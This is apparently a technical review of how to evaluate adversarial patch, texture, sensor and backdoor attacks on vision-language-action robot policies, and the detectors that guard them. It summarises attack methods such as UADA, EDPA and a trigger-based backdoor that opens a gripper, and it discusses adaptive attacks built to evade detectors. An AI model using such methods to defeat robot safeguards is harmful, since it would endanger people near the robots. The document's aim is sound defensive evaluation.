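# Fair red-versus-blue evaluation of attacks and detectors on robot policies

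## Robot policies, the attacks on them and the detectors that guard them

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers once wrote most of these programs by hand, but now train many of them on recordings of robots performing tasks. Someone who tampers with a learned policy's inputs, for instance by placing a printed pattern in view of the camera, can make the robot fail or move in unwanted ways. One response is to add a detector, which computes a suspicion score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In a red-versus-blue evaluation, the red side attacks the policy and the blue side defends it, and the testers measure how much harm the attacks still cause and how many false alarms the detector raises.

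### From camera image to action

Most of this research concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies built on a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text. A VLA model takes in one or more camera images and an instruction in plain language, such as "put the bowl on the stove". Many also take in proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The model outputs a movement command. For the arms in most of these studies, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents the command as seven numbers: a small change of position along three axes, a small rotation about three axes, and the state of the gripper.

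Models produce these numbers in different ways. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks a bin much as a language model picks the next word. The models π0 and π0.5 start from random noise and refine it into a continuous movement. They don't use bins, so an attack written against bins does not carry over to them.

Many current models also output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, from a single observation. The robot carries out these commands before the policy processes another image. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe this interval as a visual blind spot in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A detector that scores images only when the policy receives them therefore cannot raise an alarm in the middle of a chunk.

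The larger difference from older work on fooling image classifiers is that a policy runs in a closed loop. A classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph in the test set, but a policy's output moves the arm and perhaps the objects, and the next camera image shows the result. In the notation of *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers, the policy π receives an observation *o* and an instruction *u* and outputs a chunk *A* = π(*o*, *u*). Executing *A* changes the next *o*. One complete run of this loop, called a rollout, begins from a starting state (the initial arrangement of robot and objects, with the random seed) and ends in success, failure or a time limit.

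A count of wrong outputs is a poor measure of harm. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring action bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the prediction by one bin makes the output wrong but barely moves the arm. The effect of errors also depends on whether the robot recovers from them or they accumulate. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) compares two patches, both fitted to only the first 30 frames of a run. Under one patch, the robot swerved but typically recovered. Under the other, deviations accumulated on long tasks and rollouts often timed out.

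The loop also complicates detection. After a few wrong actions, the camera may show scenes that no clean rollout contains, and a detector can then raise an alarm because the arm is in an unusual position. This still counts as a detection, but it may come too late to prevent damage.

### The LIBERO tasks

Most of the studies run on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a Franka robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot can carry knowledge from one task to the next. Three suites of ten tasks each isolate one kind of knowledge. LIBERO-Spatial varies the spatial relations, LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick and place, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal while keeping the objects and layout fixed. Another hundred tasks mix these kinds of knowledge. Ninety are short, and the ten long ones form LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10. Attack studies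 mostly use Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations. Researchers commonly fine-tune a model on these and then test it from a fixed set of starting states, as *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes. Because the starting states are fixed, an attacked rollout and a clean one can begin from the same situation.

Current models have little room to improve on clean LIBERO. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measured average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1% for six of them. But in *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that success dropped from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to things like the camera viewpoint and the robot's initial pose, with no attacker involved. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues repeats a related criticism, that LIBERO's training and test configurations are nearly identical, so a high score may reflect memorisation.

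If shifting the camera can make a policy fail, a meaningless coloured square in the picture might too. A failure under an optimised patch therefore does not by itself show that the optimisation had any effect.

### How the red side attacks

An adversarial patch is a small region of the image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to mislead the model. Typical patches in these studies measure 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of its area.

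The best-known patch attack on VLA models is the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), from Wang, Han and colleagues. It pushes the predicted action as far from the correct one as the arm's limits allow. For each of the seven numbers under attack, the method finds *f*, the end of the permitted range farthest from the correct value. It then computes *s*, the average of the model's bins weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and adjusts the patch by gradient steps to minimize the sum of (*s* − *f*)². It also shears and rotates the patch at random during these steps so that the patch still works when the viewing conditions change. Another attack from the same paper, UPA, targets the three position numbers and changes the direction of travel.

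The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), introduced in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), targets a model's embeddings instead of its actions. Embeddings are the vectors into which the visual encoder converts each part of the image. The patch pushes these vectors away from their clean values and disrupts how they line up with the words of the instruction. EDPA needs only the encoder, so it can run on models that UADA does not fit.

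Patches are not the only way in:

- **Textures.** *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts an optimised texture on a sphere 3 cm across and lays it in the scene, which lowered average success by 31% to 40% over 13 tasks.
- **Sensor interference.** Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, corrupt the signal before it becomes a digital image or sound, with six attacks on cameras and two on microphones.
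- **Instructions.** *SABER* (2026) rewrites the text command. Besides failed tasks, it measures how much longer the robot's action sequence becomes than in a baseline rollout.
- **Backdoors.** Here the attacker tampers with training, and the finished policy behaves normally until a trigger appears. *TMT* describes one, DropVLA, that opens the gripper when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image.

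Later work starts from the failure rates that Wang, Han and colleagues reported at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They optimised patches on the Long suite, then ran OpenVLA on all four suites, with 500 rollouts per suite (ten tasks with 50 trials each). The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed. In these tests, UADA and UPA both target the three position numbers.

| Suite | No patch | Random-noise patch | UPA | UADA |
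|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 28.8 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Object | 11.6 | 14.8 | 77.8 | 100 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 21.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Long | 46.3 | 48.4 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Average | 23.5 | 28.3 | 89.7 | 100 |

In the noise column, which is the control, a patch with random content raised failures by about five points on average, so most of the damage comes from the optimised content. On Spatial, however, the noise patch alone raised failures by more than 13 points.

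The UADA column has a different problem, which is that failure rates are too close to 100% to rank the attacks. A simpler attack in the same experiment, which only pushes the model off the correct bin, already caused 99.5% of rollouts to fail. UADA did make the actions stray further, by 17.9% of the largest possible deviation, against 11.4% for the simpler attack. On a physical arm, the UADA patch succeeded in a little over 43% of 100 trials.

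These results are for OpenVLA, a 2024 model that failed almost a quarter of its tasks without any attack. Newer designs are harder to break with these patches, though still far from safe. In *AttackVLA*, UADA again reached a 100% failure rate on OpenVLA but averaged 39% on SpatialVLA, a 2025 model, and that 39% includes tasks the model would have failed anyway. UADA could not run on π0-fast, which does not use bins. Xu and colleagues report that every OpenVLA rollout failed under EDPA, while π0 failed in 46% of rollouts, compared with 15% without an attack and 19% under random noise.

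### How the blue side detects

The simplest detectors look for anomalies in the input. Patches often contain dense, irregular texture, so the Jedi method looks for regions of unusual entropy (roughly, disorder among the pixels), and LGS looks for abrupt local changes. Both methods come from general computer vision, and both are weak against attacks that look natural. When Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, added a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the image, both methods did no better than chance on OpenVLA.

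Other detectors read the policy's internal features. *TMT* trains two small networks on clean rollouts. One models what the representations entering the policy's backbone normally look like, and the other predicts how they change from one layer to the next. *TMT* raises an alarm when either network gives an unusually large score. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler detector, a linear classifier on the averaged internal representation at a single layer. *TMT* trains without examples of the attack, whereas a classifier that detects patches has to learn from patched images. Its score on that same kind of patch is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

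A robot's joint readings provide evidence that an image classifier lacks. The detector of Wang, Xu and Li combines these readings with the robot's known shape and the camera calibration to calculate which part of the image the arm should occupy. Separately, it scores each part of the image by how closely the policy's visual features there resemble robot rather than background. The suspicion score rises if the robot-like features are far from the arm's calculated position. The detector assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that it may miss an attack that distorts how the policy represents another object, such as a cup, but leaves the arm's features intact.

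The remaining family checks whether the policy's actions are consistent. *CertVLA* (2026) masks parts of the image and compares the action chunks that the policy predicts under each mask. If a patch is controlling the movement, hiding it should change the chunk. Chunks never match exactly even on clean images, so the method calibrates its threshold on the variation in clean episodes. It also has to run the policy many times for every decision, which is a serious drawback on a moving robot. *ActFovea* (2026) instead tests whether images and actions remain consistent with the same physical motion over time.

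Mitigation is the response to a detector's alarm, such as halting the arm, masking the suspicious region or correcting the internal features, and it can fail even when detection works. The classifier of Horiba and colleagues caught about 85% of patched inputs when the patch appeared ten times per rollout. Their mitigation, which suppresses one internal feature associated with the patch, raised success on π0.5 only from 26% to 32%, compared with 54% without an attack. Success was no higher (29%) when perfect information about when the patch was present was used, so the mitigation evidently limited recovery more than the detection did.

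Xu and colleagues reduced OpenVLA's failures under attack without a detector, by retraining its visual encoder on patched images. A single "defence success" figure would not show what each kind of defence does, because this one has no detection rate and a pure detector rescues no tasks.

### Who chooses the opponent

Attack papers sometimes include defences. Wang, Han and colleagues tried four techniques from earlier work, including JPEG compression, and report that their patches got past most of them, but they chose the four themselves. Defence papers have a similar problem, because the defenders choose the attacks. Horiba and colleagues tested only against UADA. Wang, Xu and Li used a wider set on OpenVLA, seven published patch attacks plus the added robot arm, but all the patches came from the class their check targets, attacks that transfer across tasks. To their credit, they also built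 two attacks designed to get around their own defence, though these too came from the defenders.

How much a defence appears to help can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. The encoder that Xu and colleagues retrained on EDPA patches lowered failures by 34 points under EDPA and by 19 points under UADA.

The same attack on the same model can look strong or weak depending on who sets it up. Xu and colleagues, who invented EDPA, report that it adds 31 points to π0's average failure rate. In experiments by the defenders, Wang, Xu and Li, it adds about 10. Neither group did anything improper. The likeliest reason for the gap is that the defenders optimised their patch on LIBERO-Spatial alone, because they wanted to study transfer. On that suite the two papers nearly agree, at 26 and 23 points, but on LIBERO-Object the attackers found an increase of 37 points and the defenders found none.

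A 100% attack success rate applies only to the defences the attackers tested against, often none, and a 99% detection score applies only to the attacks the defenders tested. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the attack would beat the detector, because they come from different patches, models and rollouts. To find out, someone has to run that attack against that detector, under rules that neither side wrote to favour itself.

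## What each side may know, change and spend

The rules start with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. To refute a claim, the red side must stay within its threat model. If the blue side claims only that its detector catches patches covering up to 5% of the image, an attack with a patch covering 20% may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

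### Goals and permitted changes

The easiest goal for the red side is to cause any failure, and patch studies on LIBERO mostly use it. They count every rollout that misses the task's success criterion as a success for the attack, so an arm that freezes above the table scores the same as one that sweeps a bowl onto the floor. If the goal is physical harm, the testers have to record collisions or forbidden contacts, and a rollout that only times out does not count.

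Causing a chosen wrong action is harder than causing an arbitrary failure, and the success rate alone cannot show which the attacker achieved. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to disrupt the robot's handling of one chosen object. In tasks with two objects to move, they placed the patch under the second without optimising it again. The robot had already handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failed rollouts, which is much better evidence of control than the failures themselves.

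The rules should specify the permitted change in just as much detail, by fixing the patch's area, where it may go, when it appears and whether it exists in the scene or only in the image file. Position made a large difference in the same study. The policy π0 succeeded in 77% of rollouts with the patch at the lower right of the table, in 50% with it in the centre, and in 24% with it under a task object. The patch was also large, a square 25 cm across. Even a random pattern of that size, placed under the object, lowered the success of another policy, FastWAM, from 95.5% to about 62%. A rule that allows such a patch therefore lets an attacker cut FastWAM's success by about a third without optimising the pattern.

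A digital patch is overlaid on the camera image, so the arm never hides it, whereas a physical patch appears to change shape with the viewing angle and can be hidden behind objects. Physical attacks can still be strong. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports that a printed patch 18 cm across, mounted facing the camera, cut success on two real tasks from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8%, with 50 trials per condition.

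The rules should also list what the red side may not change, such as the joint readings that Wang and colleagues' detector relies on.

### What the attacker knows

When a detector guards a robot, the attacker may have access to any combination of the policy, the detector and the alarm threshold. The usual way to grade this access comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors of manipulated images against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

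An attacker at the lowest level does not know that a detector exists, so it produces a static attack, which is prepared without regard to the detector under test. A detector that misses this attack needs no further testing. Catching it is the minimum requirement, and whether a detector meets it depends on the quality of the attack. One of the ten detectors caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, but against a stronger static attack it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images.

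A fully informed attacker has the detector's parameters and optimises against the classifier and the detector together. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the specific defence. A successful attack proves that the detector can be beaten, while a failed one is good evidence that less informed attackers would fail too, provided that the optimiser was working properly.

An intermediate attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defenders trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker can train a substitute detector, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real one. Carlini and Wagner point out that this test is only interesting when the static attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds, since it then shows how much protection comes from keeping the parameters secret.

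For one detector, which they trained on handwritten digits, the answer was almost none:

- With no knowledge of the detector, the attacker got caught 98.5% of the time.
- With full knowledge, the attack succeeded every time, and needed changes to the image only about 10% larger than without the detector.
- With a substitute trained on a separate half of the data, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as in a matching test with no detector.

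Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They explained that the 2017 paper had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then, and that its authors regretted not saying so. Their position seems right for security claims, but a static attack is still worth running to measure how much the attacker gains by adapting.

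More recent papers often use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box instead, but grey-box has no settled meaning. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by a language model, a grey-box attacker knows the format of missions, the available actions and the broad type of defence. In the partial-observation patch study, a grey-box attacker can use the policy's attention maps and gradients, which many would call white-box access. *Baiting AI* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial control systems, defines the term better by listing what the attacker has. Its grey-box attacker knows the families of detectors in use and their typical preprocessing but not their weights, training data or thresholds, and sees at most one noisy alarm signal per second. A robot evaluation could use almost the same format.

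### Why testers assume a known design

Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle that dates from 1883. Designs leak, and researchers publish most robot detectors anyway. If a detector works only while its method stays secret, one leak ends the protection on every robot that uses it.

The principle allows small secrets, such as keys in cryptography. Carlini and colleagues give two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions. The detector that held up best in the 2017 tests used such randomness. On colour photographs, it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, though still too small to see. A fixed alarm threshold is a poor secret because, if the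 robot halts at every alarm, anyone who can vary the input and watch the robot can narrow down the threshold.

The usual reply is that real attackers often know much less. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, and say that testing a spam filter against outsiders should be very different from worst-case testing of a self-driving car. Similarly, the partial-observation study calls earlier patch attacks on robots unrealistic for assuming that the attacker could optimise over a whole run.

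The attacker sees only the first K frames of a run, along with the robot's positions and actions. It fits one patch to those frames and applies it from the next frame until the end. Averaged across the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA failed in 58.7% of rollouts with K = 10 and 81.0% with K = 30. The increase was largest on Spatial, from 33.4% to 73.8%, and smallest on Object, from 83.2% to 90.7%.

These are raw failure rates, which include tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway. The Spatial result at K = 10 is only about five points above what Wang, Han and colleagues found with random noise on Spatial. A larger K gives the attacker more information but leaves fewer frames in which to use it, which is probably why K = 40 did no better than K = 30.

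Under the same limits, the average failure rate caused by the older UADA attack fell from its original 100% to about 24% at K = 10 and 59% at K = 30, though the limit of 50 optimisation steps may explain part of the drop. On Long, UADA at K = 10 caused failures in only 12% of rollouts, which is odd because other studies find far more failures on that suite with no attack. The trend within the study is therefore safer to rely on than its absolute failure rates.

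Restricting an attacker's access changes results, sometimes by a lot. A result for a restricted attacker is useful if evaluators state the restriction and report the result for a fully informed attacker alongside it. On its own, the restricted result holds only while attackers don't learn more.

### Patches that work on policies the attacker has never seen

Withholding a policy's weights gives limited protection, because a patch optimised on one policy often works on another. Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised a patch on FastWAM, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, using only tasks from the Long suite. They then tested the patch on four other policies without having queried them or used their weights. The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts, averaged over the four suites. Each figure is based on 400 rollouts.

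| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The patch did more damage to π0 than to the policy it came from, though π0 also suffered noticeably from the random one.

However, transfer can be very uneven. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a patch that suppresses the policy's perception of the real arm and looks like an arm itself. They optimised it on a version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite and tested it on eleven other models. The other OpenVLA versions failed almost every rollout. Four versions of UniVLA failed between 25% and 100%, and four of CronusVLA between 12% and 28%, compared with 4% to 14% without the patch. The average failure rate over the eleven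 models, 61.6%, describes none of these families well, so an evaluation should report transfer for each target separately.

Neither study ran a detector, so they don't show whether such patches would also get past one that the attacker has never seen. Older evidence suggests they might. When Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one detector on different halves of the data, 84% of the images that fooled one copy also fooled the other, and larger changes to the images raised this to 98%.

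### Who moves last

The 98.5% detection rate and the 100% evasion rate in the handwritten-digit test differ in who moved last as well as in what each side knew. In the first case, the defenders trained their detector on examples of the attack and then tested it on more of the same. In the second, the attacker ran the same algorithm against the finished detector. If the defenders had then retrained on the new images and stopped there, their detection rate would probably have gone back up, and they could have published that as a success without anyone having attacked the retrained detector.

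The attacker should normally move last, because a detector on a working robot stays the same for weeks or months while an attacker can study it at leisure. A fair round then runs as follows:

1. The blue side freezes the policy, the detector, the threshold and whatever the robot does after an alarm.
2. The red side optimises its attack against that frozen system, within the agreed access and budget, and then freezes the attack.
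3. The testers score both sides once, on starting states that neither has used.

The blue side may retrain after seeing the result, but this starts a new round with a new attack and new test states. Each round is scored only once because anyone who sees the test results can adjust to them.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard for language-model agents under both orders. Its main results use attacks built before the guard was final. It then reran the same attack procedure against the finished guard, with the same sample budget and three rounds of refinement. The guard still lowered attack success in all six risk categories, but very unevenly. Success fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for specification integrity. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of adaptation, though it doesn't show how well an attacker would do with many more rounds.

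### What each side may spend

The evaluation needs rules about effort as well as access. The red side's budget should cover optimisation steps, queries to the policy and the detector, simulator rollouts, restarts from new random patterns, and time spent tuning. Rollouts used to pick the best of twenty candidate patches also count towards this budget. The blue side should report how many detector designs it tried, how many rollouts it used and how long it spent on tuning.

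The number of optimisation steps is a poor measure of an attack's computation by itself. The partial-observation attack uses 50 iterations, the FastWAM patch took 8,000 updates, and Fu and colleagues ran 500 steps with 50 inner steps in each. These counts are not comparable, because every FastWAM update processes ten scenes, one for each task. Reporting computing time as well makes attacks easier to compare. The partial-observation study reports 47 to 53 seconds per patch on one H100 GPU, against 351 to 783 seconds for optimisation over the whole run.

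Tuning effort is harder to count and may matter more. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 analysis of defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing their security. If the blue side withholds its code and weights, the red side can use up most of its budget rebuilding the detector, which will then look stronger than it is. A blue side that already assumes the attacker knows its design has little reason to withhold them.

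To rank two detectors, testers should run the same attack against each with an equal budget, meaning the same number of steps, restarts and hours of tuning. The resulting ranking applies to that budget. A detector may come first only because its suspicion score is hard to optimise against, and it could lose its lead if the attacker had ten times the budget.

A claim of robustness needs testing with an attack budget so large that increasing it no longer helps. Carlini and colleagues observe that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of optimisation but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack's success rate still rises, and trying around ten random starting points. The right number of steps depends on the attack and the target. Fu and colleagues' patch caused a 100% failure rate within 30 steps on the model it was optimised on. On models it had not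 been optimised on, it was still improving well after 100 steps, by which point the older attacks had stopped improving.

Limits on queries to a real robot are easier to justify than limits on offline computing. Each query takes time and may draw attention, while an attacker with a copy of the policy can run a GPU overnight unnoticed.

### Dividing the data

The order of moves works only if each side has its own data. An evaluation needs four separate sets of rollouts:

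| Set | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Detector training | Blue side | Fit the detector on clean rollouts, plus known attacks if the method needs them |
| Threshold setting | Blue side | Choose the threshold on fresh clean rollouts, at an agreed false alarm rate |
| Attack optimisation | Red side | Fit patches and choose between them |
| Test | Testers only, after both sides freeze | Score clean and attacked rollouts |

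The testers should divide the data by starting state, not by frame. Neighbouring frames of a rollout are nearly identical, so dividing by frame would test the detector on near-copies of its training frames.

The order of moves most easily goes wrong when the blue side sets its threshold. If it sets the threshold after seeing scores from the attacked test rollouts, it has moved last, even if it never retrained anything.

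If the test assumes an attacker with limited knowledge, the red side also needs training data that does not overlap with the blue side's, though it may not need much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked one image detector, they gave the defender 95% of the data and the attacker the remaining 5%, and the attack worked as well as before.

LIBERO's fixed starting states make it difficult to keep the states used for development separate from those used for testing. Holding out whole suites is a stronger test. Liu, Lin and colleagues did this by optimising their patch on Long and testing it on the other three suites as well. But they chose the patch's position in each task using official state 0, which is apparently also one of the ten states they tested from. Testers who control the simulator can avoid this overlap by generating new starting states after both sides have frozen their work.

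### A four-step protocol from 2026

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, propose a shared protocol for robots with a world model, a learned component that predicts how the scene would change under possible actions. It has four steps:

1. State where the attack enters the system, from training data to long-term memory, and which property it targets, such as the accuracy of the robot's picture of its surroundings.
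2. For every attacked episode, record the predicted future, the safety decision and what the robot actually did.
3. Include adaptive attacks, and search over poses, layouts and lighting for the conditions in which an attack works best, since an average over them understates the risk.
4. Keep measuring after the attack ends, and report the time to detection and the time to recovery.

The second step lets testers count how often the system classified an unsafe action as safe. According to the survey, no public benchmark yet provides the records needed for this. On a robot without a world model, the step only requires saving the detector's scores and alarms alongside the arm's movements, which adds very little overhead.

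The third step of the protocol requires adaptive attacks, but none of the four steps specifies the order of moves, the budgets or how the data is divided. Two laboratories could follow the protocol exactly and reach opposite verdicts on the same detector if one let the defender retrain last and the other let the attacker retrain last.

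## Running attack and defence from the same starting states

Once both sides have frozen their work, the testers pick a starting state and run the policy from it several times, changing one thing at a time. The basic set has four rollouts: clean and undefended, clean and defended, attacked and undefended, attacked and defended. An awkwardly placed bowl starts in the same place in all four, so a difference between them can't come from one side having had easier scenes.

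### What each comparison measures

The clean, undefended rollout is the matched clean run. The attacked, undefended rollout differs from it only by the attack, so the gap between them measures the attack's harm. The clean, defended rollout shows the harm the defence does when there is no attack, for example when a false alarm halts a task that was going well. The gap between the two attacked rollouts measures how much the defence helps.

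Results are hard to interpret when one of the four is missing. Under an attack called UPA-RFAS, π0 succeeded in 98% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object with the defence of Wang, Xu and Li, and in 97% without it. Without the second figure, a reader could credit the defence for the high success rate, when in fact the attack hardly worked on that suite. Under VLA-Hijack, the same defence raised success on the suite from 25% to 97%, which is good evidence that it works against that attack.

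For a physical arm, the same group reports only three of the four conditions. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials, in 5 of 20 under attack, and in 16 of 20 under attack with the defence, which detected the patch every time. The group reports no clean trials with the defence running, so the detector's false-alarm rate on that arm is unknown.

A full evaluation adds two inputs. One is a non-optimised patch, which has the same size and position as the attack but random or grey content. The other is the adaptive attack. This makes eight rollouts from each starting state, and the table lists what each one shows.

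| Input | Undefended rollout | Defended rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What the policy does when left alone | Cost of the defence when nothing is wrong |
| Non-optimised patch | Harm from covering part of the image | Overreaction to a harmless patch |
| Static attack | Harm from an attack that ignores the detector | Protection against that attack |
| Adaptive attack | Harm that remains when the attack must also avoid detection | Protection against an attacker who knows the defence |

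The non-optimised patch has to be in exactly the same place as the attack patch, because a patch that hides an object the robot needs can cause a failure whatever its content. To avoid this, Wang, Han and colleagues chose a position for each LIBERO suite that would not hide the task's objects. The non-optimised patch also has to be tested on the same policy as the attack, because its effect can differ between policies. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a random patch lowered success on LIBERO's Long suite from 54% to 24% for OpenVLA, but only from 91% to 80% for the newer OpenVLA-OFT.

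Running the adaptive attack without the defence is easy to leave out, but it helps explain why an attack failed. An attacker who has to keep the suspicion score low may end up with a patch that evades the detector but barely disturbs the policy, which does not count as beating the defence. When Wang, Xu and Li gave more weight to avoiding detection in their attack, its success fell towards that of a random-noise patch.

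### The design in practice: RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for every row of this table except the last. Its defence, also called RECLAIM, edits the camera image and raises no alarms. It looks for regions that hold the policy's attention longer than expected, after discounting the robot's own arm. It then tries several edits on each region, such as blurring it or painting over it, and keeps the one that best draws attention away while leaving the policy more certain of its next action.

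Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks from two starting states each, giving 80 clean rollouts with the defence and 80 without. For each starting state, they also drew three patch positions from the image background and fixed them before the evaluation, giving 240 rollouts per patch condition. One of their two non-optimised patches was plain grey, and the other contained the attack patch's pixels in shuffled order, which kept its exact colours and removed only the optimised pattern.

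The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts, for all four suites together and for Long alone.

| Input | All, undefended | All, defended | Long, undefended | Long, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.75 | 67.50 | 50.00 | 30.00 |
| Grey patch | 67.92 | 59.17 | 53.33 | 28.33 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.58 | 61.25 | 43.33 | 18.33 |
| UADA patch | 0.00 | 52.92 | 0.00 | 38.33 |

In the undefended columns, UADA reduced average success to zero, while neither harmless patch changed it by as much as one point, so almost all of the harm comes from the optimised pattern. The one exception was on Spatial, where the shuffled patch lowered success from 85% to 70%.

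RECLAIM recovered much of this loss, raising success under UADA from 0% to 52.92%. But with the grey patch, which carries no attack, it lowered success from 67.92% to 59.17%. The defended policy's success was about 16 points below the clean, undefended level under UADA and about 10 points below it with the grey patch, so much of the remaining loss under attack may come from RECLAIM's own edits. Under UADA, the edited area and the patch overlapped by 51% on average (shared area divided by combined area), but with the grey patch they overlapped by less than 1%. RECLAIM was therefore mostly editing other parts of the image when the grey patch was present, and the policy may have needed those parts.

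The clean average of −1.25 points also obscures a difference between suites. Success rose from 75% to 80% on the three shorter suites and fell from 50% to 30% on Long. The fall on Long is only four rollouts out of 20, which would be weak evidence alone, but success there also fell by 25 points with each of the harmless patches. Oddly, the defended policy did better on Long under attack (38%) than with a clean image (30%). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the drop in success is on Long, and suggest that longer action sequences may amplify small errors.

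Zhu and colleagues did not run the bottom row of the eight-rollout design. They generated all their patches beforehand and did not optimise them again against RECLAIM, so 52.92% measures protection against a static attack. The result also varied between static attacks, with the defended policy reaching 53.75% under EDPA and 54.58% under UPA-RFAS, but only 38.33% under UPA, which had been the weakest of the four attacks without the defence. On NORA, another VLA model, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only from 37% to 40%, compared with 61% on clean images.

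Success rates from a simulator may also leave out the time a defence takes. RECLAIM averages 549 milliseconds per control step, about twice as long as the undefended policy. Most of the extra time goes into a full search that runs every 20 steps and takes almost six seconds. A simulator can wait for the next command, but a person or a conveyor belt near a real robot may keep moving. A fair comparison should report decision time alongside success rates, or keep the simulation running while the defence computes.

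### What several detectors can share

Comparing detectors that only monitor takes far fewer rollouts than comparing defences that intervene. In logging mode, a detector records its scores and alarms but doesn't intervene, so the rollout continues as it would have without it. Any number of detectors can score the same recording, and testers can add more months later. The recording has to contain the images exactly as the policy received them, the joint readings, the instruction and the predicted actions, along with the policy's internal features for detectors that use them.

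Wang, Xu and Li compared six detectors in a similar way. For each attack and suite, all six scored the same 280 clean and 280 attacked images, seven from each of 40 episodes. But the detectors would need to score whole rollouts, not single images, to show when in a rollout each would first raise an alarm and how many clean rollouts contain at least one false alarm.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of failure detection, scores its detectors on whole recorded rollouts and describes how episode length can inflate those scores. On LIBERO-Spatial, successful episodes stopped early (after a median of 13 replanning steps) while failed ones ran to the limit (a median of 28), and the number of steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. Any detector that scores an episode by its highest reading benefits, because a longer episode gives it more chances of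 a high one. Attack detectors face the same problem, since attacked rollouts often run until the time limit. Testers can avoid it by comparing clean and attacked rollouts over the same number of steps, or they can at least report how well episode length alone detects attacks.

Once a defence intervenes, the recording is no longer valid for it, because the arm moves differently and the images that follow change too. Each intervening defence therefore needs its own run from the same starting state. Zhu and colleagues ran PAD, an older patch-removal method, from the same starting states and patch positions as RECLAIM, and it reached 40.83% under UADA. They also tested a method called APEX, but only on the Object and Goal suites, so its average of 47.5% should be compared with RECLAIM's 67.5% average on those two suites, not with RECLAIM's overall 52.92%.

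If a detector only watches until its first alarm, testers don't have to rerun the whole rollout with the defence on. The defended rollout is the same as the logged one until the alarm, so they can restore the simulator to that moment and run only the rest. If there is no alarm, the logged outcome already applies. This method works only if testers can restore the state exactly and repeated runs agree, and neither is guaranteed.

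The detectors can't share an adaptive attack, because the attacker optimises a different patch for each one. A recording made with a patch built to evade one detector is weak evidence of how another would perform against a patch built to evade it. In this part of the evaluation, the detectors share only the starting states, rules and budgets.

Comparing three detectors in logging mode takes six rollouts per starting state: one clean, one with the non-optimised patch, one with the static attack, and one adaptive attack for each detector. Comparing three intervening defences takes 18. All three defences share the undefended clean, patch and static-attack rollouts, but each needs five more of its own. Four are defended runs, one on each of those inputs and one on the adaptive attack against that defence, and the fifth is an undefended run with the same adaptive attack.

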